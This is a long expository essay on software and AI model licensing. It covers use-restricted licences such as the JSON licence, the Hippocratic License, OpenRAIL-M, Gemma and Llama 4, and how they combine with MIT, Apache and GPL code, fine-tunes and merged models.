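Ascensio relies on the part of section 7 that lets authors require recipients to preserve "reasonable legal notices or author attributions". Kühn answers that a logo is neither. He adds that the two terms trap distributors, who must display a logo they have no permission to display. If he is right, the logo rule is a further restriction and Nextcloud could remove it. Nextcloud cites Kühn, the foundation and the Dutch lawyer Maurits Westerik in support. These are opinions, not rulings, and when Kühn wrote in mid-April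 he was still offering to testify if the companies went to court.

Ascensio's argument could not be made for a ban on military use, which bears no resemblance to a legal notice or an attribution. The problem from Neo4j would remain. Ascensio says that it is the original licensor, and on the American judge's reading Nextcloud could not remove Ascensio's term even if it was a further restriction. That reading does not bind European courts, and a case between these companies might produce the first considered judgment on the question. Until then, Kühn admits, relying on the removal clause takes courage, because companies that add such terms tend to be quick to sue. A volunteer project will usually find it easier to use other code.

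### Permissive projects and the JSON licence

Use restrictions do not conflict with permissive licences, so an MIT project could lawfully include the map library despite its military ban. But users would no longer be free to do anything they like with the combined software, and distributors that accept only free software would refuse to ship it. One sentence in the licence for some small programs caused both problems for years.

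JSON is a simple text format that programs use to exchange data. Anyone may use the format, but Douglas Crockford, who did much to make it popular in the early 2000s, published his code for reading and writing it under the MIT licence with one line added: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The licence makes this line a condition of its permission to use, copy, modify and sell the code. Taken literally, this means that someone who uses the code for evil infringes copyright merely by copying it.

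Developers asked Crockford to drop the line, and he refused. Koch's 2010 message to a Debian mailing list, *The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil*, reports that Crockford ended their exchange with "If you cannot tolerate the license, then do not use the software." Koch asked the list for a definitive yes or no on the licence. Debian treats it as non-free and keeps code under it out of its main distribution. Fedora, another Linux distribution, does not allow it either. The Free Software Foundation classes the licence as nonfree because a restriction on use conflicts with freedom 0. It accepts that the line may be unenforceable but declines to presume so. All three bodies judged the licence by its text rather than by the chance of a lawsuit from Crockford, and made no exception for a restriction that may be a joke.

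The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred projects under the Apache 2.0 licence, at first let its projects include code under the JSON licence. In November 2016 it moved the JSON licence to its list of licences that projects may not include, and it gave projects that already depended on the code until the end of April 2017 to remove it. Its policy is that people who receive an Apache release should not meet restrictions beyond those of the Apache licence, and the JSON licence adds one by banning the use of the software for evil. Including the code did not create a legal contradiction, because Apache's projects do not use copyleft.

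The code was small, but replacing it took work. Many Java programs used Crockford's library directly, and others contained it only because another component did, so developers first had to find it. They could then switch to a different JSON library and rewrite every part of the program that called the old one, or use a substitute with the same interface. Android's developers had independently written such a substitute under Apache 2.0, and others repackaged it for general use. The programming language PHP had a similar problem because its JSON parser contained some of Crockford's code. Linux distributions substituted a separate parser, and PHP 7, released in 2015, included a newly written one. The Java library's maintainers dropped the clause and placed the library in the public domain in 2022, long after much of this work was complete.

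Coraline Ada Ehmke's Hippocratic License was a much more serious attempt than the JSON licence to forbid harmful uses. Ehmke, a software developer, published it in 2019, when many programmers were protesting against technology companies' contracts with American immigration authorities. The first version added to the MIT text a ban on knowingly using the software to harm people in violation of the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Later versions described the forbidden conduct in more detail and let authors choose among optional modules. Despite this care in defining harm, the licence received the same verdict as the JSON licence. The Open Source Initiative said publicly that it was not an open-source licence, and the Free Software Foundation classes it as nonfree.

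### Reasons for the rule, and the ethical reply

Critics of the JSON licence most often complain that nobody can tell what it forbids. *Apache and the JSON license* (elw, 2016), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, gives the example of the US National Security Agency, whose staff would call their surveillance good while many others call it evil. Another reader objected that "good" and "evil" do have meaning, since nearly everyone agrees that it is good to rescue someone who has fallen off a cliff. A third replied that agreement about clear cases is not enough. A licensee has to be able to classify almost everything she does in advance, because one wrong guess exposes her to a claim that she broke the terms.

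One commenter defended the licence as legal drafting, arguing that a court would be unlikely to throw the clause out at an early stage because whether a use was evil would be a question of fact. This makes the licence riskier for a company considering the code, because a dispute could go all the way to trial.

Better drafting reduces vagueness but does not remove it. The Universal Declaration is more precise than "Evil", but it was written mainly as a standard for nations, and somebody still has to decide when a firm's use of a date-parsing function violates it. Not every ban is this vague. "No military use" is fairly clear for an army, although less so for a company that sells boots to the army.

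Clear bans cause a different problem because they accumulate. A Linux distribution contains tens of thousands of packages from thousands of authors. If one author bans military use, another bans oil exploration and a third bans gambling, someone who needs all three packages can use them together only for purposes that no author has banned. A new restriction may narrow the permitted uses but cannot widen them. Attribution notices accumulate too. Stallman gives the example of a BSD distribution with more than 70 of them, but a user can comply by shipping a long text file. That would not help an oil company whose operating system contains a package it may not use.

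A common list of restrictions would solve much of this, because combining programs that use the same list would add no new restrictions. But software authors would have to agree on what to forbid, and the bans Kuhn came across, on armies, named companies and commerce, suggest that they do not agree.

Another argument against use restrictions is that they give developers power over users. The developer of a popular library can set rules that apply worldwide for as long as the copyright lasts, and users can neither vote on those rules nor repeal them. The developer can also exempt anyone he likes. Crockford has told audiences that IBM's lawyers once asked him for an exception, and that he gave the company and its "minions" permission to use one of his programs for evil. In his account, a large company obtained by private request a permission that smaller users did not have.

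In one sense every copyright owner has this power. The LWN commenter who defended the licence as legal drafting also noted that the code was Crockford's to license as he saw fit, and that he had not misrepresented the terms. The argument about power gives projects a reason not to build shared software on code with use restrictions, but it does not show that authors have no right to impose them. Kuhn and other activists thought that the rights to copy, modify and redistribute should stay unrestricted even for people who used the software for activities that some of the activists found abhorrent.

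Supporters of ethical licensing reply that allowing every use is also a moral choice. An author who expects a police force to use her program to track refugees, and who licenses it for any purpose, has decided that the force's freedom matters more than the harm it will do, and she remains responsible for that decision even if she calls the licence neutral. They can add that free-software licences have never been neutral. The GPL uses copyright to advance a view about how people ought to treat one another. GPLv3 requires companies that sell consumer devices containing GPL software to let the owners install modified versions, because the Free Software Foundation regards locking them out as an abuse. The foundation therefore cannot object to use restrictions merely because they write values into a licence.

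The foundation's defenders give an answer that is more practical than moral. The GPL's conditions apply when someone distributes the software, and they protect the people who receive it, who can check whether they got the source code and complain if they did not. A use restriction usually protects outsiders, such as the refugees, who may never learn which program the police used. To enforce it, the author would need to know what users do in private. This explains why copyleft has been easier to enforce than a ban on harm would be, but it does not show that outsiders matter less than recipients.

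The stronger case against use restrictions in software is that they mostly burden the wrong people. The known problems with the JSON clause fell on Debian volunteers, Apache's projects and the developers of PHP, and Crockford had no quarrel with any of them. One LWN reader remarked that evildoers do not care about licences, so a licence like Crockford's is toxic only to "the good guys". That is too sweeping, since a large company with a cautious legal department may well obey a clear ban even when it would rather not.

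## What restricted model licences require

Crockford's ban on evil was one sentence long, while the OpenRAIL-M licence that BigScience published in August 2022 has twelve numbered paragraphs and an attachment listing thirteen forbidden uses. The drafters had to decide what counts as a copy or a modified version of a model, which is a file of numbers and not a program. They also wanted the bans to apply to people who would never deal with BigScience, such as the customers of a company that had fine-tuned the model.

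### Weights, code and derivatives

The licence treats the parts of an AI release separately. "Model" means the weights and other parameters, including saved checkpoints and the optimiser states that let a developer resume training. "Complementary Material" means the documentation and the accompanying code for running and testing the model and preparing its training data. The licence gives no rights in the training data itself.

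The use restrictions apply to the Model and its derivatives but not to the Complementary Material. A police force could take a data-cleaning script from the release and use it in a crime-prediction system without breaching the licence. Only the M licences make this exception. The RAIL Initiative also offers OpenRAIL-S, which puts use restrictions on source code. A developer who wanted to add such code to a GPL program would be in the same position as the developer with the map library.

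BigScience's OpenRAIL-M licence defines derivatives to include "all modifications to the Model", so a fine-tuned version is a derivative. The definition also covers some models that copy no weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, often using the existing model's answers to many questions. The new model has its own weights, and a copyright lawyer could argue that it contains nothing of the original. It is still a derivative under OpenRAIL-M, because the definition includes any model created by transferring "patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" to make it perform similarly, and gives training on synthetic data as an example.

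The condition about similar performance limits this considerably. Suppose a firm has an OpenRAIL model write 10,000 imaginary customer complaints and uses them to train a program that sorts real complaints by department. The sorter does not behave like a language model, so it is probably not a derivative, and the firm can license it as it likes. A chatbot trained on the same model's answers is probably a derivative. The question is harder when a developer's web-scraped training data happen to include text from an OpenRAIL model. The definition probably does not cover her model, because she was not trying to imitate the OpenRAIL model and may not know the text is there. But the definition sets no minimum amount of synthetic text, so a developer who did intend some imitation cannot avoid it on the grounds that she used very little.

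### Permissions from Apache 2.0, with one added condition

OpenRAIL-M's copyright and patent grants closely follow Apache 2.0. BigScience and any other contributors give a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, adapt, sublicense and distribute the model and the code. They also license their patents, with a rule on patent lawsuits like Apache's. A table comparing several licences in the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* shows OpenRAIL-M matching Apache 2.0 on redistribution, disclosure of source code and copyright notices, and differing only in having use restrictions.

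The two licences differ a great deal in what a distributor must require of recipients, which the table does not cover. Paragraph 4 of OpenRAIL-M includes Apache's usual conditions that distributors give recipients a copy of the licence, mark changed files and keep the existing notices. Ahead of these, it adds a condition that the use restrictions "MUST be included as an enforceable provision by You" in any agreement that governs the use or distribution of the model or a derivative. The distributor must also notify recipients of the restrictions and, under paragraph 5, require "all of Your users" to comply with them.

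OpenRAIL-M defines distribution to include offering the model as a hosted service, through a website or an API. Like the AGPL and unlike the GPL, it therefore applies to a company that offers the model from its own servers without giving customers a copy, and that company has to include the use restrictions in its customer terms.

A distributor of an OpenRAIL model must pass on its use restrictions but may otherwise set "additional or different license terms and conditions". For example, a firm that fine-tunes such a model on hotel bookings and licenses it to a travel agency can charge any price, keep its training data secret and forbid the agency to alter or share the model. But it must keep the ban on impersonation, and the agency must impose the same ban on travellers who use its assistant.

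OpenRAIL-M has the source code and sale terms of a permissive licence, but its use restrictions apply to every copy and derivative, as copyleft terms do. An OECD entry on the licence describes these restrictions as "copyleft-style behavioral-use clauses". According to the entry, a ban may deter the person who reads it but has no effect on people who use someone else's fine-tuned version, so the licence requires each distributor to repeat the ban.

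Although OpenRAIL-M resembles copyleft, it lets distributors add restrictions of their own, which the GPL forbids. This difference matters when combining the two licences. A model fine-tuned by several companies in turn may carry more restrictions than BigScience wrote. It cannot carry fewer unless the original licensor agrees, because distributors may not remove restrictions.

BigScience invites anyone whose use falls under a ban but seems harmless to contact the licensor, who may authorise that specific case. The RAIL Initiative gives the same advice to a developer who has fixed the weakness that led to a restriction, and adds that the licensor would have to relicense the model to her separately. This process is more principled than Crockford's favour to IBM, but it has the same drawback, since the user of a fine-tuned model may be several steps away from the only party who can lift the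 ban.

A licence's name does not show which uses it bans. OpenRAIL++-M, a later version, is a template in which the licensor fills in the list of banned uses. BigScience's list begins with any use that breaks an applicable law, so breaking local law anywhere also breaches the licence. The annotated Open Source Definition does not allow licences to incorporate export controls in this way.

### Outputs and remote control

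Under paragraph 6, BigScience "claims no rights in the Output You generate", but users may not use that output in any way that breaches the licence. A campaigner who generates a defamatory leaflet breaches the licence, and breaches it again if he prints the leaflet a year later. A model trained on the output in order to imitate the original counts as a derivative, so it is also subject to conditions.

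Paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise" when someone violates the licence, to update the model electronically, and to modify its output through updates. It does not give the licensor the technical means to do so. The licensor cannot remotely restrict or update a model that someone has downloaded and runs on a disconnected computer. The clause has more practical force when the licensor also hosts the model. BigScience nevertheless cites it as an example of how a licensor can respond to misuse.

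The last sentence of paragraph 7 requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". According to the RAIL Initiative, BigScience had in mind cases where a new version would repair a critical failure. Developers objected that the sentence could oblige them to pay for every upgrade, even one to a worse model. OpenRAIL++-M dropped the requirement, and BigCode, a related project for models that write code, planned to do the same.

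### What the drafting leaves unclear

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell asks whether the flow-down duty binds the final recipients of a model. He starts with the phrase "enforceable provision by You". On one reading, the distributor must be able to enforce the bans. On another, "by You" attaches to "included", so the distributor only has to include the bans, and who can enforce them is left open. A clearer sentence would have helped, though who may sue over a breach also depends on contract and copyright law.

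Mitchell finds a similar gap in paragraph 5, where a distributor must "require" its users to "comply". The licence never states that users must agree to anything. He would have added the word "agree", which lawyers associate with a contract. Without it, a company that only posts the thirteen bans on a web page can argue that it has required compliance, even though no visitor accepted them and a court might find that no visitor was bound. He also could not tell whether a distributor has to act against violators. To "require" compliance might mean complaining to them, threatening them or suing them, and he could argue for or against a duty to take such steps.

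Mitchell sees some value in use restrictions because he thinks a credible legal threat can deter people even if nobody sues. But he complains that the drafters could have made the threat more credible. A stronger licence could clearly require distributors to bind their users to the restrictions, make distributors enforce the terms and report suspected violations to earlier contributors, and let people harmed by a misuse enforce the bans themselves. He wonders whether the drafters included the restrictions partly to express ethical concern.

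BigScience's announcement of the licence, which predates Mitchell's criticism, addresses a small part of it. Enforcement is left to the discretion of whoever adopts the licence for a model, so the original licensor has no duty to pursue anyone. The announcement does not cover companies in the middle of the chain. The RAIL Initiative's chatbot example, in which the customer contract has to repeat the restrictions, suggests that the licence was meant to bind each customer. A company that already makes customers accept terms can do this by adding a paragraph. The gap matters more for free demonstrations and anonymous downloads, where there may be no contract to add it to.

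OpenRAIL-M also does little to protect recipients' permissions. Under the GPL, every recipient automatically gets a licence from the original authors, so nobody in between can narrow it. OpenRAIL-M has no equivalent clause. The travel agency in the example above would receive a copy of OpenRAIL-M, with its irrevocable right to modify and share, along with a contract from the small firm that forbids both. The firm's contract probably takes precedence for the fine-tuned version, since paragraph 4 allows different terms for a derivative "as a whole". To get the open terms, the agency would have to start again from the original model.

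Permissive licences can also leave a buyer without the original permissions, but the buyer of a closed product built on MIT or Apache code usually takes on no duties beyond those in the seller's contract. The travel agency must still follow all thirteen bans, even though it loses the permissions.

### Google's terms for Gemma

Google adapted this structure for Gemma, its family of open-weight language models. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* repeat much of OpenRAIL-M's definition of a derivative, including its treatment of distillation and synthetic data, and impose a similar flow-down duty. Since a revision on 1 April 2026, the terms have applied only to the models listed in their appendix. The next day Google released Gemma 4, which Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) describes as the first Gemma under Apache 2.0. The restrictions therefore apply to older Gemma models and anything developers have built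 from them.

Google's version avoids one of the ambiguities that Mitchell found. It requires the distributor to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision in any agreement" and omits the confusing "by You", but it doesn't specify who must be able to enforce them. It is also clearer than BigScience's version because it expressly excludes outputs from the definition of a derivative. A poem written by Gemma is not a derivative, although a model trained on thousands of such poems to write like Gemma is one.

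In other respects the Gemma terms give the licensor more power. BigScience put its bans in the licence itself, so they stay as they were when the user accepted them. Google puts its bans in a separate document, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which it reserves the right to update "from time to time". A firm could therefore fine-tune Gemma for a permitted use that Google later bans. The firm might argue that it accepted only the earlier policy, but the main terms incorporate the policy by its web address, without a date, which favours Google's position.

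Google also reserves the right to restrict use remotely if it reasonably believes someone has broken the terms, whereas OpenRAIL-M refers to an actual violation. If a user breaches the terms, Google may terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy they hold of Gemma and any derivative. A company that has spent months fine-tuning Gemma, or has distilled it into a model of its own, would lose that work. OpenRAIL-M has no general termination clause, though its permissions are conditional on obeying the licence.

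### The Llama 4 licence

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants narrower rights than OpenRAIL-M. The licence is worldwide and royalty-free, but it is also "non-transferable" and "limited", and it is neither perpetual nor irrevocable. The same terms cover the weights, the documentation and the code that Meta distributes with the model, including code for training and fine-tuning. Someone who takes only a script from Llama 4 must therefore obey Meta's use restrictions, though they could use a script from an OpenRAIL release without such restrictions.

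Meta also binds downstream users, but where OpenRAIL-M requires each distributor to write the bans into its own contracts, Meta requires distributors to pass on a copy of the Llama agreement. That agreement treats anybody who uses or distributes any part of Llama 4 as having accepted it. It incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which contains the bans and forbids licensees to "allow others" to do what it prohibits. The agreement does not expressly require distributors to put the bans in their customer terms, though a cautious company will do so anyway.

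Meta's bans differ in substance from BigScience's. OpenRAIL-M prohibits medical advice outright, whereas Llama's policy prohibits the "unauthorized or unlicensed" practice of medicine, so a qualified doctor can use Llama for work that OpenRAIL-M forbids. Meta is stricter in other areas, banning military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an electricity company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid, even if the government has certified it as an infrastructure operator, but it may use Llama for other tasks, such as writing to customers. Researchers, government agencies and others whose use is prohibited can ask Meta for permission, and Meta considers each request separately.

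The policy also forbids licensees from removing Llama's safety measures or enabling functions that Meta has disabled, so they are not allowed to retrain the model to get around its refusals.

Several of Meta's other conditions have no counterpart in OpenRAIL-M:

- Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a product that contains it, must prominently display "Built with Llama". In Meta's view, a mention on the last page of a four-page article is not prominent enough.
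- Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to train or improve another model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama".
- A licensee who sues anyone on the ground that Llama 4 or its outputs infringe the licensee's intellectual property loses the licence. Apache's clause covers only patent suits, but this one would also affect a novelist who sued over copyright.
- Licensees must indemnify Meta against claims by third parties that arise from their use or distribution of Llama.

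The naming duty is wider than BigScience's definition of a derivative because it does not require the new model to perform similarly to the original. If the firm with the complaint sorter had used Llama 4 to write its 10,000 sample complaints, it would have to give the published sorter a name beginning with "Llama". The Llama 2 licence was stricter and forbade people to use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model (Meta, 2023). Meta's FAQ now describes the old rule, for Llama 2 and Llama 3, as a ban on training any other AI model, which is broader than the wording of the Llama 2 licence. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed such training, subject to the naming duty.

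Meta's requirement to use its trademark might have created the problem that Kühn described in the OnlyOffice dispute, where distributors had to show a logo that they had no permission to show. Meta avoided this by granting a limited licence to use the word "Llama" to meet the requirement.

A company with more than 700 million monthly users has no rights under the Llama 4 licence until Meta chooses to grant some. Meta measures this once, for the calendar month before Llama 4's release, so a start-up that passes 700 million users later keeps its licence. The count includes users of all the company's products and those of its affiliates, including hardware customers, whether or not the products use AI. People who receive Llama inside a finished product are exempt from this rule.

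Meta's most unusual restriction is in the last part of the use policy, so someone who reads only the licence would miss it. Meta withholds the basic licence for any multimodal Llama 4 model (one that handles images as well as text) from individuals living in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Both released Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so the exclusion covers all of the released weights. It applies to developers but not to their customers. An American company can build a product with Llama 4 and sell it in France, and its engineers in Paris may work on it, but a French company cannot build the same product. The exclusion applies even if the French company's use is entirely beneficial, because it depends on where the licensee is based.

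The three licences compare as follows:

| Term | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 | Older Gemma models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code released with the model | No use restrictions | Same terms as the weights | Outside the terms |
| Location of the bans | Attachment to the licence | Separate policy | Separate policy that Google may update |
| Model trained on outputs | A derivative if meant to perform similarly | Name must begin with "Llama" | A derivative if meant to perform similarly |
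| Passing on a modified version | Any terms that include the bans | Meta's agreement and "Built with Llama" | Any terms that include the bans and do not conflict with Google's |
| Excluded licensees | None | EU developers; companies over the user threshold, unless Meta agrees | None |
| Remote restriction by the licensor | Reserved | No such clause | Reserved |
| Termination for breach | No general clause | Meta may terminate; user must delete Llama | Google may terminate; user must delete Gemma and derivatives |

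Meta, like Google, has since released a newer model under Apache 2.0. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) gives this licence for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released in August 2026 for running AI agents on a user's own computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) welcomed the model as open source. Meta's own FAQ does not use that term for Llama, and describes its licence as a "bespoke commercial license". Google said it switched to Apache 2.0 to spare developers "the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Both companies still use restricted licences for some models. Llama 4 remains under Meta's community licence, and Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which cover its models for medical developers, follow the structure of the Gemma terms, with a separate section of use restrictions and permission to set other terms alongside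 them.

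## Which combinations of models and code conflict

A developer who uses a library in a program usually copies its code or links the two so closely that they run as one, and copyleft depends on that closeness. A program that uses a model often copies nothing from it. The program reads the weights from a file, does arithmetic with them, and could load a different file instead. The comparison between models and libraries is therefore weak while code and weights stay in separate files. It is much stronger when someone makes one model from another, because the new model contains or imitates the old one and nobody can separate the two.

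*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that "merging" and "linking" have fairly settled meanings for code, while the possible derivatives of a model include fine-tunes, its outputs, models distilled from those outputs, and agent systems that coordinate several models. Licences differ on which of these they treat as derivatives, so whether a combination conflicts depends on the licence text as well as on what the developer did.

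### Code that downloads a model by name

The licences do not conflict when an MIT-licensed program names an OpenRAIL model on Hugging Face and downloads the weights the first time someone runs it. The user receives the model from its publisher, on the publisher's terms, and the developer distributes the model's name but not its weights. In BigScience's licence, the conditions in paragraph 4 apply to people who host, reproduce or distribute the model.

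*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licence labels, describes a broader duty, under which applications that use a model must include its terms, whatever licence their own code has. That is right for an application that ships or hosts the model, but it seems too broad for one that only names it. The best support for the broader view is paragraph 5, which obliges a licensee to make "all of Your users who use the Model" comply with the bans. A developer who tested her program with the model is a licensee, and the people who run the program could count as her users. She has little reason to rely on the narrower reading, because she can easily name the model's licence and link to its bans in one sentence of the documentation.

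Her code stays under MIT, and anyone can use it with another model. Some software collections may still exclude it. The Free Software Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* advises that a program that cannot run without a nonfree library cannot be part of a free operating system. A program that works only with an OpenRAIL model would meet the same objection, while one that works with many models, some of them free, should not. In *Packaging Weights/Pre-trained models for PyTorch*, Fedora Linux developers asked whether weights are ordinary non-code content or something special. They treated the Llama licence as a separate matter because Fedora's legal team had already disallowed it.

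### An installer that ships the weights

If the developer puts the weights in her installer so that people can work offline, she becomes a distributor of the model and has to meet OpenRAIL-M's conditions for distributors. The MIT licence allows this, but she can no longer offer the whole download under MIT alone. A download page that reads "License: MIT" would be wrong, even though her own source files are still under MIT.

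*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* describes a harder case, in which an MIT application uses an OpenRAIL-M model trained on a dataset whose Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use and requires adaptations to carry the same terms. The paper concludes that no single downstream licence can satisfy all these obligations. But the developer can leave the code and the weights under their own terms, so she does not need a single licence. The installer does not include the dataset, so the dataset's terms matter only if they carry over to the weights. If they do, the model's publisher had no right to offer it for commercial use, and the developer cannot fix that by adding a notice.

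### HiDream-I1 and its MIT label

The Chinese company HiDream released its image generator, HiDream-I1, under an MIT label. The system consists of several models. According to the licence section reproduced in *HiDream I1 Full FP8*, a model card on Hugging Face, MIT covers the transformer, which generates the picture. A component that converts between pixels and a more compact form comes from another image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell]. The text encoders, which turn the user's prompt into numbers for the transformer, come from Google's T5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the card, users are asked to follow the licence terms of these components.

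According to HiDream's instructions, its script downloads Llama from Meta's page on Hugging Face, which works only if the user has accepted Meta's licence and logged in. HiDream does not distribute Llama with its own files, so the MIT licence does not conflict with Meta's terms. The MIT label is accurate for the transformer, but it is misleading for the system as a whole because Llama is under Meta's licence.

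Users still objected to the combination. *Why did you mix proprietary Llama with Free Software?*, a Hugging Face thread started by JLouisBiz, argues that it keeps HiDream-I1 out of free operating systems. One reply called the model "proprietary, not MIT" and added that the Llama encoder puts the generated images under Meta's licence as well. The reply is partly right. Anyone who runs the standard script uses Llama, so Meta's bans apply to that use. Under Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, a company that was above the 700-million-user threshold when Llama 3.1 came out also needs separate permission. The transformer file itself remains under MIT.

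In practice the transformer is hard to use without Llama. Users in the thread suggested Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B as substitutes, but each language model encodes text differently, and the transformer was trained on Llama's encoding. HiDream or someone else would probably have to retrain it to work with another model.

Downloading Llama separately also does not remove Meta's naming requirement for models trained with Llama. HiDream presumably trained the transformer on Llama's encodings of picture captions. Meta's wording covers using Llama itself as well as its outputs, though the drafters may have been thinking of generated text. On a literal reading, the name "HiDream-I1" breaches Meta's terms even though the release contains none of Meta's weights.

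*HiDream HQ models*, a third-party package of the parts, lists a licence for each file: MIT for the transformers, Meta's licence for the Llama encoder and Apache 2.0 for a version of T5. An installer that ships several models needs a list like this. Anyone who redistributes the Llama encoder must also include a copy of Meta's agreement, not just name it in the list.

In May 2026 HiDream released a successor, HiDream-O1-Image, in which one transformer handles both text and pixels (HiDream, 2026). It has no separate text encoder, so users don't have to download a Llama encoder. HiDream presents this as a technical feature, not as a response to the complaints.

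### GPL programs that load restricted weights

Whether OpenRAIL weights conflict with a GPL program depends largely on whether they are part of the program or only distributed alongside it in an aggregate, because the GPL does not extend to the other works in an aggregate. The Free Software Foundation explains what being part of the program means, using a GPL program P and an added module Q. Someone who receives P and Q together under the GPL can delete P and keep Q, still under the GPL. If Q were a set of OpenRAIL weights, the recipient would then hold them without the use restrictions, which the distributor has no power to remove. The licences therefore contradict each other if the weights are part of the program.

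The foundation's test for whether two modules form one program depends on how they communicate and what they exchange. Modules in the same executable file are definitely one program, and modules designed to run linked together in shared memory almost surely are. Modules that communicate through command-line arguments or network sockets are normally separate programs, unless they exchange complex internal data structures. The foundation leaves the final decision to judges.

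This test assumes two pieces of running code, but weights don't run. The foundation's answer about interpreters, which are programs that execute scripts, is more useful. The foundation considers a script "just data" to the interpreter and says the GPL cannot limit what data people use an interpreter on, so a GPL interpreter can run a nonfree script. The same reasoning should apply to weights, which are numbers for the program to multiply and so are more clearly data than a script's instructions.

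Ordinary practice supports this reading. A program for running language models can open thousands of weights files, and many programs can open the same file. GPLv3 defines an aggregate as a collection of separate and independent works that are not by nature extensions of the GPL program and are not combined with it into a larger program. An interchangeable weights file fits that description well, even if it comes in the same download as the program.

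The GPL's exception for aggregates is a poor fit for a model file made for one program. Stockfish, a GPLv3 chess engine, uses a small neural network to judge positions, and *Are neural nets (the weights file) copyrightable?*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, debates what the GPL means for such networks. According to one participant, a separate component is an aggregate only if it neither extends Stockfish nor combines with it into something larger. Otherwise it needs a licence that complies with the GPL. A chess network does a job that programmers used to do with handwritten rules, and it is hard to call the network independent if it works in only one engine and that engine plays badly without it. Compiling the network into the executable would also bring it within the Free Software Foundation's clearest example of a combined program.

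Code released with the weights can create a separate conflict. Model releases often include program files that define the model's structure, and a program that imports them is linking to code. BigScience's exemption for code lets a GPL program use such files without taking on use restrictions. Meta's Llama 4 code carries the same use restrictions as the weights, so a GPL program distributed with that code built in would be under conflicting licence terms even if the package left out the weights. Developers can avoid this by using an independent implementation. HiDream's example code, for instance, loads Llama through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is under Apache 2.0.

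Lawyers disagree about the foundation's test. In *GPL and non-GPL binaries in one distribution*, a contributor to an Open Source Initiative mailing list called the foundation's analysis wrong and argued that linking matters only if it creates a derivative work under copyright law. On that view, loading restricted weights into a GPL program is even less risky, because reading a file makes neither the program nor the file a derivative of the other. ifrOSS's *When does independently developed software have to be licensed under the GPL?* is more cautious and calls independence a judgement call, but it accepts that an independent program can have any licence when it is on the same disk as GPL software.

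The French consultancy inno3 has drafted an interpretive note for projects to attach to a copyleft licence. Its premise is that free software with a built-in AI model is not truly free if the developer withholds the model's "recipe", which for inno3 includes the weights. Owners who adopt such a note would make it harder for others to argue that the model is only data. But a note that added duties beyond those in the GPL could itself be a further restriction, and it could not change the terms of other people's GPL code.

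The safest arrangement is for a GPL program to load interchangeable weights from a separate file. Even then, GPLv3 treats the collection as an aggregate only if its distributor does not use copyright in the collection to limit users' rights beyond what the individual works permit. An installer that makes people accept the OpenRAIL bans for "this software" would restrict the GPL program as well, so the bans have to apply to the model alone. The Free Software Foundation similarly advises distributors who ship free and proprietary programs together to make it clear to users that they have received two separate things.

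A developer who owns all the GPL code can also remove the doubt by granting an exception for the restricted weights, using model wording published by the foundation. This approach does not work if the program includes even one GPL library owned by someone else.

### Fine-tunes and quantised copies relabelled as Apache 2.0

Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on smaller hardware. A quantised copy keeps most of the original's structure, so it counts as a modification under OpenRAIL-M, as a fine-tune does. Labelling either one Apache 2.0 wrongly drops the use restrictions.

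The terms don't contradict each other, so the developer can fix this by publishing her version under the wording of Apache 2.0 plus the thirteen restrictions. She could not honestly call the combined licence Apache 2.0, but she can release her training script and any dataset she wrote herself under plain Apache 2.0.

She might also publish only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that users apply to the original weights. The adapter contains none of those weights, so the case for treating it as a copy is weaker. It still looks like one of the "works based on the Model" in BigScience's definition, since it can't be used without the model.

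Models relabelled with a more permissive licence mislead developers who build on them. In the HiDream thread, one user suggested replacing the Llama encoder with Llama-3.1_OpenScholar-8B, a research model that the user described as a true Apache 2.0 fine-tune of Llama 3.1, and speculated that significant research might allow its makers to change the licence. Another user replied by quoting Meta's clause, which requires a copy of Meta's agreement with any derivative work, and with any product "including another AI model" that contains Llama. The clause has no exception for research. Even if HiDream had adopted the OpenScholar model in good faith, its obligations to Meta would have been the same, because the people who relabelled the model could not give away rights they didn't have. Wang and colleagues also found licence conflicts between Llama 2 and Apache-labelled models built on it.

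### Merged models

Developers can merge two or more models with the same structure, for example by averaging their weights. Every weight in an averaged model depends on all the parent models, so a developer cannot remove one parent and keep the rest, as she could with a library in a program. She also cannot claim that the parents are an aggregate, because the merged model is a single work.

Merging two models with restricted licences usually reduces users' freedom but doesn't create a contradiction. Suppose one company fine-tuned an OpenRAIL model and added a ban on gambling, and another fine-tuned the same model and added a ban on political advertising. The merged model has to carry the original thirteen bans and both new ones. Some licences are less strict about the wording. Under BigCode's licence, people who share a modified model must provide a model card at least as good as the original,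 but they may include "the same set of use restrictions or a similar one", according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023). One well-drafted list of bans might therefore cover both parent models.

Restricted licences could still conflict if they set requirements that a single model cannot meet together. Meta's rule that a model's name must begin with "Llama" causes no conflict in a merge with an OpenRAIL model, whose licence has no naming rule. If another company's licence required names to begin with its own brand, nobody could publish a merge of the two models without breaching one of the licences.

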